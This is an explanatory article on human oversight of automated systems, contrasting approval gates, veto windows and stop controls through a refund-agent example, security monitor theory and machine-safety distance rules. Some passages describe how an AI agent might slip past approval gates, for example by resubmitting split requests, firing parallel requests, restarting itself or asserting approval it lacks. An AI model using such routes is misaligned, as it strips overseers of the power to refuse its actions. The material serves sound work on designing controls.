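# Approval gates and stop controls in the human oversight of automated systems

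## What monitoring loops, gates and stops are

Human oversight of automated systems means putting people where they can prevent or correct what a machine or program does. Autopilots, factory robots and trading programs all work under some form of it, as do AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that take actions such as editing files or moving money. Most oversight takes two forms. In a monitoring loop, the system acts on its own while someone watches and may intervene. At a gate, the system chooses an action but cannot take it until someone approves. A person usually does the watching or approving, though a second program can do either.

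The quickest way to tell a gate from a monitoring loop is to check whether the system can proceed when the overseer does nothing. It can in a monitoring loop, but not at a gate.

### One agent under three arrangements

Suppose a shop lets a software agent issue customer refunds. The agent issues two 50-dollar refunds a second, so the shop pays out 100 dollars a second, or 6,000 dollars a minute. One afternoon the agent starts refunding orders that nobody paid for.

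Suppose first that the shop has put a gate in front of the payments, so every refund waits in a queue until a clerk approves it. When the clerk refuses a bad refund, the money stays in the account. If all the clerks go to lunch, refunds pile up and customers complain, but the account loses nothing. The drawback is that the gate slows refunds down. The agent proposes 120 refunds a minute, and a clerk who needs ten seconds for each can review only six, so the shop would need twenty clerks to keep up.

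A veto window takes less labour. It gives a person a fixed time to refuse an announced action, which goes ahead if nobody does. Suppose the agent announces each refund, waits thirty seconds and then pays. About sixty refunds are waiting at any moment, and a clerk who spots a bad one can refuse just that one. But the window protects against bad refunds only while the clerk is watching. If the clerk leaves for a minute, 120 refunds go out, as many as if there were no window, and only the newest sixty can still be refused when the clerk comes back.

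In the monitoring loop, the agent issues refunds immediately while the clerk watches a running total and can press a stop button. A stop, or halt, is a command that ends or pauses activity already under way. Suppose the clerk notices after thirty seconds that the total looks wrong and presses the button. Sixty refunds, worth 3,000 dollars, have already gone out, and the stop prevents only later ones. A stop is also less selective than a refusal, because it ends good refunds along with bad ones. It can interrupt work partway through, so the designer has to choose a safe state, meaning one in which the system can remain without doing much harm.

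Developers of AI agents already use versions of all these controls. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds a model and turns it into an agent, describes three common patterns. One is "pre-execution approval", a gate at which the agent pauses before every potentially consequential action. Another is "escalation triggers", where the agent runs alone until it meets a risk signal, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation, and then halts and asks. This amounts to a monitoring loop for ordinary actions and a gate for flagged ones, and how well it works depends on the signals.

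The remaining pattern, "post-execution review", is harder to classify because it covers two cases. After the agent acts, a person inspects the results either before the agent commits them or before it continues. If a coding agent edits a private copy of a program and a person decides whether the edits reach the real one, the review is a late gate. If the agent has already changed the real program and is waiting for permission to take its next step, the review can stop that step but not the change already made.

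### The point of no withdrawal

The commit point settles such cases. It is the moment after which the system can no longer withdraw an action by itself. The refund agent reaches it when it sends the payment to the bank. Before then, the shop can delete the refund without anyone outside knowing. Afterwards, the shop has to ask the customer or the bank to return the money, and either may refuse.

Designers have some control over where the commit point falls. If the shop collected its refunds in a file and sent the file to the bank once an hour, a refund could be withdrawn for up to an hour after the agent decided on it, with no change to the agent or the clerk.

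Official and academic accounts of oversight use the same idea, though not always the same word. The European Union's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, focuses mainly on oversight while a system is running. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) describes this as the stage when an operator can still review the system's behaviour and intervene before its output takes effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets a slightly different deadline. Its real-time overseer halts, modifies or overrides single outputs before harm or a breach of the rules occurs.

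An action's harm can come later than its effect. When a control program wrongly opens a valve, the effect is immediate, but the tank may take ten minutes to overflow, and an operator who sees the level rising can still close the valve. Engineers would want to know the time to harm, which runs from the first detectable sign of a fault to irreversible damage. The refund agent leaves no time to step in, because the money is lost as soon as the agent pays it out.

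### Alerts that block and alerts that ask

Many people encounter gates as warnings on a screen. A blocking alert prevents the action, while an overridable alert interrupts the user, who can dismiss it and go on. In medicine, these are called hard stops and soft stops. A prescribing program might block an order for ten times the maximum dose, but only require the doctor to confirm an order for a drug that once gave the patient a rash. The shop could likewise block any refund larger than the original purchase, and show a warning that the clerk can dismiss when approving a customer's third refund of the month.

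In medicine, a hard stop holds back an order that has not yet gone out. It does not end anything already under way, so in the terms used here it is a gate operated by a program, despite its name. A soft stop is much weaker, because the person who receives the warning can also dismiss it. One remedy is to give that power to someone else. Under the "four-eyes principle", in the sequential form that the EDPS describes, one operator makes the decision and a second confirms or challenges it.

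### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on automation often call the person at a gate a "human in the loop" and the person watching a running system a "human on the loop". The loop is the cycle in which a system senses its surroundings, decides, acts and senses again. The system cannot complete this cycle without the person in the loop, whereas the person on the loop watches it run on its own.

In practice, people often use "human in the loop" for both arrangements. One reason is that in everyday English, keeping someone in the loop only means keeping them informed. Another is that real systems have loops inside loops. A pilot who sets a heading and an altitude on the autopilot no longer makes the small corrections in roll and pitch, so the pilot has left the innermost loop but is still in the next one out, choosing where the aircraft goes. Whether the pilot counts as "in the loop" depends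 on which loop the speaker means.

Broad definitions of oversight do not distinguish gates from monitoring loops either. The EDPS asks for at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. Gaube and colleagues likewise require people who monitor and intervene, such as a radiologist who corrects errors in a computer-written report on a particular patient. If the hospital releases no report until the radiologist has signed it, the radiologist's review is a gate. If reports go straight to the ward and the radiologist corrects errors as they turn up, the review is a monitoring loop, and a surgeon may already have read the uncorrected version. A hospital with either arrangement could truthfully say that it has a human in the loop, so it is safer to ask what happens if the person does nothing than to rely on that phrase.

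### Levels of automation

The distinction goes back to work on underwater machines. In the 1970s, divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot that would do varied one-off jobs on the seabed unaided. The practical option was a remote-controlled vehicle with a computer that could handle short stretches of work alone while a person watched, which engineers called supervisory control. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the field and included a table setting out, step by step, how a person and a computer might divide a task.

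Almost half a century ago, an experimental manipulator arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a monitoring loop with a stop. The operator built up a list of commands, for instance to grip a nut, turn it half a revolution, pull, and repeat if the nut resisted. When the operator pressed a button marked "execute", the arm worked through the list alone. At any time the operator could take control by pulling on the control stick, or could press "stop", after which nothing moved until the operator told the arm to continue or go back to standby.

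According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels to counter the popular notion of the time that a system was either automated or not. Their original table ran to three pages. Later writers shortened it to the ten-line version that most people know, which begins with a computer that offers no help and ends with one that does the entire job. The levels that matter here are level 5, "Computer executes that recommendation when and if the human approves", and level 6, "Computer allows a restricted time for human veto prior to automatic execution", as worded on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site.

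Level 5 is the gate and level 6 is the veto window. Moving from the gate to the veto window changes what happens when nobody responds, even though the two are only one step apart on a ten-step scale. If no clerk looks at a refund, it stays unpaid at level 5, but at level 6 it is paid once the veto window closes.

The monitoring loop is harder to place on the list. It fits best at level 7, where the computer chooses a method, carries it out and "necessarily informs the human". But level 7 only requires the computer to inform the human, who may or may not also have a stop button. The scale leaves out the stop button because of its purpose, more than through a flaw. Critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, and *Modeling Human–System Interaction* replies that the levels in the 1978 report were never meant to provide any. They sort systems by who decides and who is informed,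 and don't measure how good the means of intervening are.

### Consent and exception in the cockpit

In aviation, the two arrangements are called management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, the automation cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees. Under management by exception, it can start actions on its own, and they go ahead unless the pilot objects. The Airbus A320 is an early example of management by consent. Its flight computer may hold a complete programme for the descent, but the aircraft will not leave cruising altitude until a pilot acts to enable it. Much of the rest of a modern flight is managed by exception. The computer follows its programmed route until a pilot changes the instructions, often because air traffic control has asked for something different.

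"Exception" is the looser of the two terms because it covers both the veto window, in which the pilot can object before anything happens, and the monitoring loop, in which the pilot objects after the aircraft has begun to turn.

*Automation Management Strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for consent, and the reason pilots cited most was control. Their preference moved towards exception when time was short, when the workload was high or when the task was not critical. The survey also found that 78.2% had been surprised by automation at some point. Pilots' preferences do not show how well they catch errors under either arrangement. However, two of the three conditions that shifted their preference, short time and high workload, are ones in which giving consent is itself a burden.

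The watcher's job draws the opposite complaint. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating more and more jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. The clerk with the stop button has such a job, because on most afternoons the total climbs as it should and the clerk has no reason to intervene.

### Permissives and trips

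Engineers make the same distinction in industrial equipment. A permissive is a condition that must be true before a machine may start. A trip shuts down a machine that is already running. On a gas furnace, the permissive is a completed purge, which means a fan has to blow any leftover gas out of the chamber before the fuel valve can open. The trip happens if the flame later goes out, when a sensor closes the valve before unburnt gas can build up. Engineers often call both interlocks, which causes much the same confusion as "in the loop".

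A gate works like a permissive whose missing condition is somebody's approval, and a stop button is a trip that a person operates. A permissive usually governs the start of a run, as the purge does before a furnace is lit. A manager who switches on the shop's refund agent each morning is therefore providing a permissive for the day, not a gate on the 7,200 refunds that the agent can issue in the following hour. To gate those refunds, the shop must make each one wait for approval, allow no way around the check (complete mediation, in computer security), and block payments whenever the check is broken or unanswered (failing closed, in engineering).

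Furnace engineers distinguish a trip from a permissive, and a plant normally has both. The two are easier to confuse in software, because the stop button is on the same screen as everything else and the person beside it is called an overseer. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) counts it as an error to treat "an available takeover button as proof of effective control". People tend to assume that such a button gives the overseer a refusal gate, which is the power to keep something from taking effect by refusing it. The term has no settled technical definition, so a vendor can apply it to almost any product with a stop button. The clerk in the shop can end the afternoon's refunds, but that may not let the clerk refuse an individual refund.

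## Deciding whether a stop control counts as a refusal gate

An ordinary stop button is not a refusal gate, because refunds go out without waiting for the clerk's answer. Some stop controls come closer. One kind that does qualify is a program that checks each action beforehand and halts the agent if the action would break a rule.

Published usage gives little help in deciding which stop controls count as refusal gates. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) uses "refusal gate" for a pattern of activity inside a language model that training creates and that leads the model to refuse a request. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses "soft gate" when an agent acts, notifies the user and offers an undo, and "hard gate" when the agent must wait for approval. Its soft gates include sending an email, which can't be undone once the recipient has read it. A refusal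 gate in the plain sense, a power to keep an action from taking effect, needs four features.

### A four-part test

A control is a refusal gate over a given kind of action if it meets these conditions:

1. Every effect of that kind passes through the control.
2. The check comes before the commit point.
3. Silence blocks the action.
4. A refusal binds, even if the system makes several attempts at once or tries again.

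Whether a control counts as a gate depends on which effect is in question, so the test starts by naming that effect. If the shop's agent can issue both refunds and vouchers, but only refunds enter the clerk's queue, the shop has a gate on refunds but not on giving away money, because vouchers bypass the queue.

Rules that let some actions skip human review narrow a gate in the same way. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" in which deny rules block dangerous actions, allow rules pass low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The rules and the person together may gate everything the agent does, but the person gates only the actions that the rules leave undecided.

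The commit point matters because a clerk who reviews refunds after the bank has received them can identify a bad one but can no longer refuse it.

Restarts and timeouts can show whether silence blocks an action. The software in *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) keeps a risky action in a "pending approval" state, even through a system restart, until a person confirms it. Silence blocks less reliably when a prompt times out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists several responses to a timeout, including asking again, giving up, or going ahead with a "safe default". If the default is to carry out the action, the approval prompt is a veto window.

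The hardest condition to check from outside is whether a refusal binds. An agent refused a $50 refund might ask for two of $25, or send the same request to a different clerk. *agent-risk* (2026) found that treating such refusals as final would have led to approving a gate that failed in live runs. Parallel requests cause a different problem. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found that one action can complete while another awaits approval.

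An approval can also become outdated before the action runs. In *Faramesh* (2026), a proposed control layer for agents, a person's approval changes the recorded state of the system, which then checks the action again before releasing it. If the action is a refund and a colleague has refunded the same customer by telephone in the meantime, the new check can catch the duplicate.

None of the conditions concerns the clerk's judgement. A clerk who approves everything unread is still operating a gate, though a useless one.

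### Four controls put to the test

The table applies the test to refunds. The stop that stays engaged appears twice because pressing it changes the answers.

| Control | Does every refund pass it? | Does the check come before payment? | Does silence block? | Does a refusal bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button | No | No | No | Only until something restarts the agent |
| Thirty-second veto window | Yes, if every refund enters the window | Yes | No | Yes, if the agent cannot resubmit |
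| Approval prompt | Yes, if no rule or side route skips it | Yes | Yes, unless a timeout approves | Yes, if it also holds parallel and repeated requests |
| Stop that stays engaged, before anyone presses it | No | No | No | Nobody has refused anything yet |
| The same stop, afterwards | Yes, if it cuts off every payment route | Yes | Yes, until someone resets it | Yes |

The veto window fails only on silence, and how much that matters depends on how many refunds the clerk examines. The window works as well as a gate for those refunds, but it only delays payment of the rest. With one clerk reading six refunds a minute, the other 114 are paid unexamined when the window closes. At a gate, they would wait, and the shop would soon notice that it needed more clerks. The window hides this shortage because business carries on as usual.

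A stop control that stays engaged until someone resets it is an ordinary stop button that refuses nothing until it is pressed. It then works as a closed gate, refusing every action the agent requests until the reset. *enclawed* (2026), a framework for securing AI assistants, has a stop of this kind alongside a separate approval queue. Once an operator stops an agent's session, the software does not allow the session to return to the running state. If an action is waiting for approval at the time, the stop overrides the pending decision and the action fails.

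This closed gate refuses all refunds, good and bad. How long it stays closed depends on who can reset it. If the agent can restart itself, or a scheduling program restarts it each hour, the refusal lasts only until the next restart.

### The reference monitor

The test comes from computer security. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it worried that a legitimate user would write a program to reach other people's files. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do.

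Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the monitor, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

Honeywell's GCOS III operating system did not meet the requirements for a reference monitor, which must check every access and be small enough to test completely. The hardware confined each user's program to its own section of memory. But to read or write anything elsewhere, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. Even if the operating system itself counted as the monitor, it was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too large to test completely.

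Anderson also observed that any program allowed to run without the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. This applies to allow rules. If the shop lets refunds under 20 dollars skip the clerk, the rule that identifies those refunds is part of the gate, and someone has to test it as thoroughly as the rest.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed complete mediation among eight design principles: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. It also made them wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Their glossary defines a simple human gate, the "prescript", as a rule that people must follow before they get access, which gives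 someone a chance to judge whether they need it.

Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, explains why silence should block an action. They credited it to E. Glaser, who later chaired Anderson's panel. It says that a system should grant access only when it finds a reason to permit it. If a mechanism that grants permission breaks, it tends to refuse and people complain at once, whereas a broken mechanism that excludes things tends to let them through, and nobody may notice.

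Staff soon notice when the shop's approval queue breaks, because refunds stop and customers call, but a disconnected stop button looks like a working one until the clerk needs it.

These principles are still taught. In *Principles*, material for a university course on computer security, Levchenko (2017) reprints the page that sets them out. But Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that complete mediation had "failed to thrive", while other principles had become staples of the field. So someone assessing a supposed gate would do well to look first for routes around it.

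### What a monitor that can only halt is able to enforce

Anderson's monitor can refuse one request and let the program continue, whereas a stop control can only end the run. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out what such a control can achieve. Schneider's monitor watches each step a program is about to take and terminates the program if the step would break the policy.

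Suppose the shop's rule is that the agent may refund an order only if somebody paid for it, and only once. Call the list of completed refunds good if every refund on it obeys that rule. A monitor that checks beforehand works like this:

1. At the start of the day the list is empty, so it is good.
2. The agent proposes a refund. The monitor holds it and works out whether the list would still be good with this refund added.
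3. If so, the monitor releases the refund, and the longer list is good.
4. If not, the monitor halts the agent. The refund never goes out, and the list stays as it was.

Every round that begins with a good list ends with one, so a good list can never turn bad. A control that can only halt the agent may still be a gate, because halting the agent has the same result for the offending refund as refusing it.

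If the monitor sees a refund only after the bank has paid it, a bad refund will already be on the list. The monitor can halt the agent immediately, but the list stays bad because no later event can make that refund proper. The halt can only prevent further bad refunds.

A monitor that sees only the effects of actions can still enforce a limit on their total, if it can halt the agent before the next action exceeds that limit. Suppose refunds are 50 dollars each and may total no more than 1,000 dollars a day. The monitor can enforce this limit exactly by halting the agent after the twentieth refund, before it pays another. But the monitor can't judge individual refunds in advance, so it can't enforce the rule that each one must match a paid order. The first twenty refunds don't show whether the twenty-first matches a real order.

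Schneider showed that, in general, a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties. Roughly, a rule is a safety property if whether a run obeys it depends on that run alone, and any run that breaks it does so at a definite point, after which nothing can repair the breach. The monitor is limited to these rules because it has information only about what the program has done so far and is about to do, not about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

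This rules out some things the shop might want. "Every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets one" is not a safety property, because however long a customer has waited, the refund could still come. "The agent's decisions do not depend on the customer's surname" is also ruled out, because checking it would require comparing each decision with the one the agent would have made for a customer with a different surname. Schneider's example of a rule with this difficulty is a ban on information flowing from one part of a program to another.

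In another of Schneider's examples, a monitor prevents a seller who has taken a customer's payment from doing anything except provide the service. But it cannot make the seller provide it, because the seller may stop acting altogether. Gates in general share this limitation, so a refund gate can hold back bad refunds but can't make good ones happen. A gate that never opens lets no bad refund through and passes the four-part test, so passing doesn't show whether a gate is worth having.

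A monitor that works by halting the program can't enforce some safety properties. For example, a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, because a breach happens at a definite moment. Halting the program doesn't prevent the breach, since time keeps passing. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps.

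*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) extended the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe, such as the ticking of a clock. One sample policy forbids any login for three units of time after a failure. A monitor can enforce this by blocking logins, even though it controls neither failures nor time. Another policy requires a delivery within three units of each request, unless the system stops in the meantime. No monitor can guarantee this, because it cannot prevent the deadline from passing.

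A veto window combines a rule of each kind. Software can guarantee the first, "pay no refund until thirty seconds after announcing it", which resembles the login policy. But the window's protection depends on the second, "a clerk examines every refund within thirty seconds", which resembles the delivery policy and which software can't guarantee. An approval gate relies instead on the rule "pay no refund until a clerk has approved it", which software can enforce by holding back the payment. The gate therefore blocks unapproved refunds even if the clerk is late or never comes.

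Refusing one refund doesn't require ending the whole run. Basin and colleagues point out that the program could instead ask permission before each action it controls, and try something else if the answer is no. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) built on their earlier model of monitors that can suppress a single dangerous action or insert an action on the program's behalf. An approval prompt that blocks one refund and lets the agent continue is a monitor that suppresses actions.

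### Attempts and effects

When an agent can continue after a refusal, it matters whether the refused request itself broke a rule. Suppose the agent asks to pay an unapproved refund and the gate blocks the payment. The agent has broken the rule against unapproved refunds only if that rule prohibits asking to pay them, rather than just paying them.

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, separates refusals from stops in a design for monitoring AI agents. A refused request belongs in the audit record as an attempt, but not in the list of completed effects, because the requested action was not carried out. If a monitor enforces "never request an unapproved refund", one bad request permanently violates the rule, and a policy of blocking on every violation then blocks all later requests too. This fail-stop behaviour, as Ferrando calls it, is like a stop control that stays engaged,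 except that it is automatic. Ferrando points out that the blocking is not evidence that the later requests are unsafe.

Ferrando's alternative is a recoverable gate, which checks whether the current request is permissible given what has actually happened. It can refuse an unapproved refund and then pass an approved one a minute later. Wiping the monitor's memory after each refusal instead might be easier, but it can erase information the monitor still needs. In the shop, the monitor might lose the record that a manager had withdrawn an approval that morning.

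Ferrando proves that such a gate keeps every unsafe effect from happening, on four assumptions:

- Every effect passes through a decision point.
- Decisions and effects happen one at a time, so the gate compares each request with what has really happened so far.
- The system must wait for the gate's verdict, and the gate rejects every action that would break the rule.
- A rejection, or a failure of the gate, keeps the action from going out.

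The proof's conditions largely overlap with the four-part test, but they also require the gate to recognise every bad action. This is necessary because the proof guarantees a safe outcome, whereas the test checks only whether a refusal would take effect.

The assumption that the gate handles requests one at a time is easy to overlook. Suppose two requests to refund the same order arrive together. The gate checks both against the list of earlier refunds, finds none for that order and approves both. The customer is refunded twice, even though the gate checked each refund before payment. To prevent this, the gate has to check and release each refund in one indivisible step, so that the first refund is already on the list when the gate checks the second.

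Ferrando tested the design with scripted sequences of actions. One monitor checked that approvals were recent enough, and another checked the content and destination of outgoing reports. Together they blocked all six unsafe requests and none of the 28 safe ones, while either monitor alone let two unsafe requests through. After the monitors refused one report, a later acceptable report still went out, as a recoverable gate should allow. The test shows that the mechanism works on cases built for it, but not how often a real agent would find a gap.

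In a further test, Ferrando removed the labels that tied each approval to a particular incident, and approval for one incident then let through a report about another. In the shop, the gate therefore has to check that the clerk approved the specific refund requested. It has to check this against the clerk's own record, because the agent's statement that it has approval doesn't prove that it does.

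### Structure or function

People disagree about whether the silence condition belongs in the test. On the structural view, the condition is decisive, and a stop is never a gate because the action goes ahead if the overseer does nothing. *V1 — Human-in-the-Loop*, an entry in a personal catalogue of design patterns for agents, takes this position. It describes the approval gate as a checkpoint that the agent cannot pass "without a human verdict", and as "in direct tension with" having a human on the loop.

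The main advantage of the structural view is that anyone can check it by sending the clerk home and seeing whether refunds still go out. The answer doesn't depend on how alert the clerk is or how fast the agent runs.

On the functional view, it doesn't matter whether a person refuses by withholding approval or by pressing stop, as long as the refusal could still have taken effect before irreversible harm. LUMINA-30, a small and little-discussed framework for reviewing AI systems, uses a similar test. Its *Formal Oversight and Effective Refusal* asks: "Was effective human refusal still possible before irreversible consequences occurred?" The framework defines refusal as effective if the right person or body can meaningfully withhold, stop, suspend or challenge the system in time. If reviewers can't verify that such a refusal was possible, they are to assume that it wasn't.

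Arden (2026) explains in *When human oversight still exists* that the framework responds to a worry that oversight can survive on paper after intervention has stopped working in practice. The framework is non-binding and claims no official adoption, so its only authority is its argument. The argument is still serious, because the structural view cannot account for a gate that exists only on paper.

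The refund queue is a gate on both views, as long as the clerks can keep up with it. The views differ on the veto window. On the structural view, the window is not a gate, because refunds go out even when the clerk is away. On the functional view, the answer varies by refund, because the clerk can effectively refuse a refund there is time to examine but not the other 114 that minute.

A weakness of the functional view is that whether the stop button counts as a refusal gate depends on which harm one has in mind. If the harm is the loss of a single 50-dollar refund, the button always comes too late to prevent it. If the harm is the bankruptcy of a shop with 600,000 dollars in the bank, a loss of 6,000 dollars a minute leaves the clerk 100 minutes to press the button, which is plenty of time. A vendor will naturally prefer to judge the button by a harm it can prevent.

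The hourly payment file is a problem for the structural view too. Suppose the shop sends refunds to the bank in one file each hour, and pressing stop also holds the file. A clerk who presses it after half an hour keeps 3,600 refunds, worth 180,000 dollars, from going out. Under the structural view, the stop control is still not a gate, because the file goes out on the hour if nobody acts. The shop could create a gate by requiring a clerk to sign each file before it goes out. But a full file holds 7,200 refunds, which would take one clerk twenty hours to read at ten seconds each, so the refunds would get hardly any scrutiny.

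It seems best to reserve the word "gate" for controls that block an action until someone approves it, because they block it whether or not anyone is paying attention. The functional question is still worth asking about every gate and every stop, because a stop that passes it may protect the shop better than a gate where the clerk signs without reading.

### Where the system ends

Sometimes two people agree about how a control works but disagree about what to call it because they draw the system's boundary in different places. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight. They use "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight either reviews what has already happened or works at the level of policy, to detect failures, correct them or discourage new ones. Oversight meant to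 prevent a failure needs a control to act through. A clerk who watches the refund total is performing oversight, and the stop button is the control that lets the clerk act on what they see.

Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated factory line with a human quality inspector at the end. If one treats the line and the inspector as separate systems, the line turns out finished products with no human in its loop, and the inspector provides oversight by correcting its mistakes afterwards. If one treats them as a single system, no product is finished until the inspector passes it, so the inspector is a human in the loop. The machines and the inspector do the same work under either description, and Manheim and Homewood regard the choice as a management decision, though one with practical consequences for how people run the system.

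Naming the effect being controlled removes most of the difficulty in deciding whether a control is a gate. Wherever one draws the boundary, the inspector is a gate on shipping, because no product leaves the factory until the inspector passes it, but not on manufacturing, because the line has already used up the metal before the inspection.

The shop can describe its signed hourly file in the same two ways. If it draws the boundary around the agent, the clerk reviews decisions the agent has already made, whereas if it draws the boundary around the whole shop, the clerk approves payments before they leave. The clerk is a gate on the payments under either description. But if the agent, as soon as it decides, emails each customer that a refund is on its way, the clerk is not a gate on that promise, and refusing the file will leave up to 7,200 customers expecting money.

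## Calculating whether a stop can act in time

A stop control prevents a harm only if everything it depends on happens before the harm does. Someone or something has to notice the fault, someone has to decide to stop, the command has to reach the machine, and the machine has to come to rest. These delays follow one another, so they add up:

detection + decision + transmission + stopping + margin < time to harm

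Both sides have to start from the same moment, the first detectable sign of the fault.

The tank overflows ten minutes after a valve wrongly opens. If the level alarm sounds after four minutes, the operator needs two more to work out which valve is open, and the valve takes one minute to close by remote control, the total is seven minutes, which leaves a margin of three. If the operator instead has to walk five minutes to the valve and spend a minute closing it by hand, the total is twelve minutes and the tank overflows, however skilled the operator is.

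When the total delay is too long, a person with a stop button can't be the safeguard. An automatic stop removes the decision time, but it still takes time to detect the fault and bring the machine to rest, and those delays must satisfy the same inequality. If they don't, the action needs an approval gate, which has no such deadline.

The designer can also try to change the numbers, for example by slowing the machine down. None of this helps with a fault that gives no sign until the damage is done, because there is no time to act before the harm occurs.

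### Safety distances around machines

A power press drives a die down onto sheet metal with enough force to cut off a hand. Many presses have a light curtain across the front, a row of light beams that stops the press when something breaks one, without a human decision. The designer can allow more time for the press to stop before a hand reaches the die by moving the curtain further away, so the timing inequality becomes a minimum distance between the curtain and the die.

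Suppose the hand moves at speed K and the curtain is a distance S from the die. The hand reaches the die S/K seconds after it breaks the beam. If the press needs T seconds to become safe, S/K must be at least T, so S must be at least K × T.

This calculation is the core of ISO 13855, the part of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) that covers where to put safeguards. Engineers long used it in the form S = K × T + C, where C allows for how far a hand can get past the device before the device reacts. The 2024 edition, which replaced the 2010 one, split up that allowance. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the new formula as S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z. D<sub>DS</sub> is the reach past the device, and Z covers factors such as measurement error and brakes that weaken with use.

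K is 2,000 millimetres per second for a reaching arm and 1,600 for a walking person. If the arm speed gives a distance above 500 millimetres, the designer may recalculate with the walking speed, but the distance used may not be less than 500. T includes the response time of the sensor and controls as well as the stopping time of the machine. A designer who measures T uses the highest of ten measurements rather than the average, because a hand may reach the press when it is slowest to stop.

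Under the simpler rule in section 1910.217, the US regulation for mechanical power presses, the safety distance must be greater than 63 inches per second times the stopping time of the press. *Machine Guarding* (2024), from the compliance-guide publisher J. J. Keller, quotes this rule for two-hand controls, which make the operator hold down a button with each hand. The regulation applies the same formula to light curtains, so a press that stops in 0.2 seconds needs its curtain more than 12.6 inches from the die, and one that takes half a second needs it more than 31.5 inches away.

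The US rule assumes a hand speed of 63 inches (1,600 millimetres) per second, which is the same as ISO's walking speed. Both rules give a distance of 800 millimetres, before any allowances, for the press that takes half a second to stop. For the faster press, ISO uses its higher arm speed and gives 400 millimetres, compared with 320 under the US rule.

The simple US formula also counts only the stopping time of the press. OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, from the US workplace safety regulator, gives a fuller version that meets the industry's own press standard. It adds the response times of the control system and the light curtain, a time allowance for variation in the brake, and a distance for how far a hand can penetrate the curtain. If the extra delays come to 0.09 seconds on the press that stops in 0.2 seconds, the required distance grows by almost half, from 12.6 inches to about 18.3,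 before the penetration allowance.

The calculated distance protects only against the movements assumed in the calculation. ISO 13855 doesn't cover people who run, jump or fall towards the machine, or parts that fly out of the machine.

For a mobile machine, the 2024 edition also adds the distance the hazard can travel before it stops, allowing for any speed it gains before the controls respond. Software can have the same problem, since a fault that makes an agent issue bad refunds may also make it issue them faster. A calculation that uses the normal rate will then underestimate how many bad refunds are issued before the stop takes effect.

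### When the guard has to stay locked

Some machines take so long to stop that no practical distance is enough. Suppose a heavy drum coasts for ten seconds after the power goes off. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 16 metres in that time, and few workshops could put the fence that far from the drum.

An ordinary interlocked door has a switch that cuts the power when someone opens it. This automatic stop comes too late here, because the person can reach the drum while it is still turning. Guard locking solves the problem by keeping the door shut until the danger is over.

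ISO 14119, the part of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) that covers interlocks, defines such a guard as one that must be closed and locked before the machine can run and that stays locked until the risk has ceased. To decide whether a door needs a lock, the designer compares the time the whole system takes to become safe with the time a person takes to reach the danger.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation makes this comparison mandatory. The text on EUR-Lex requires a locking device on a movable guard wherever an operator could reach the danger zone before the risk has ceased. The regulation becomes binding on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *EU Machinery Regulation from 2027*.

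This is an established engineering rule for choosing a gate over a stop. It is based on comparing two times, regardless of how careful the workers are or how rarely anyone opens the door. The gate here is on the person's entry, because the person is the one who can be made to wait. With the refund agent, the payment has to wait.

The lock also needs a reliable way to detect when the danger has passed. Some devices release a key after a fixed delay. If the delay is ten seconds and a worn brake lets the drum coast for twelve, the door can open two seconds too soon. A lock that senses whether the drum has stopped avoids that error, though the sensor can fail. A lock can also trap someone inside, so ISO 14119 covers releases that let the person escape.

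### Braking curves worked out backwards

A train can't wait at a door, and at high speed it needs kilometres to stop. The European Train Control System, ETCS, supervises its speed and position and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. The point that the train must not pass is known in advance, so the on-board computer starts there and works backwards. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) explains the calculation, which in outline goes like this:

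1. The computer works out the emergency braking curve, which gives the highest speed, at each distance from the target, from which the emergency brakes could still stop the train in time.
2. It moves back from that curve to allow for speedometer error and for the seconds the brakes take to build up force. This gives the intervention limit, where the computer brakes without the driver.
3. It moves back another four seconds of travel to the permitted speed. A driver who exceeds it hears a warning and still has time to brake before the computer does.
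4. It moves back nine seconds more, to the point where the display first invites the driver to brake.

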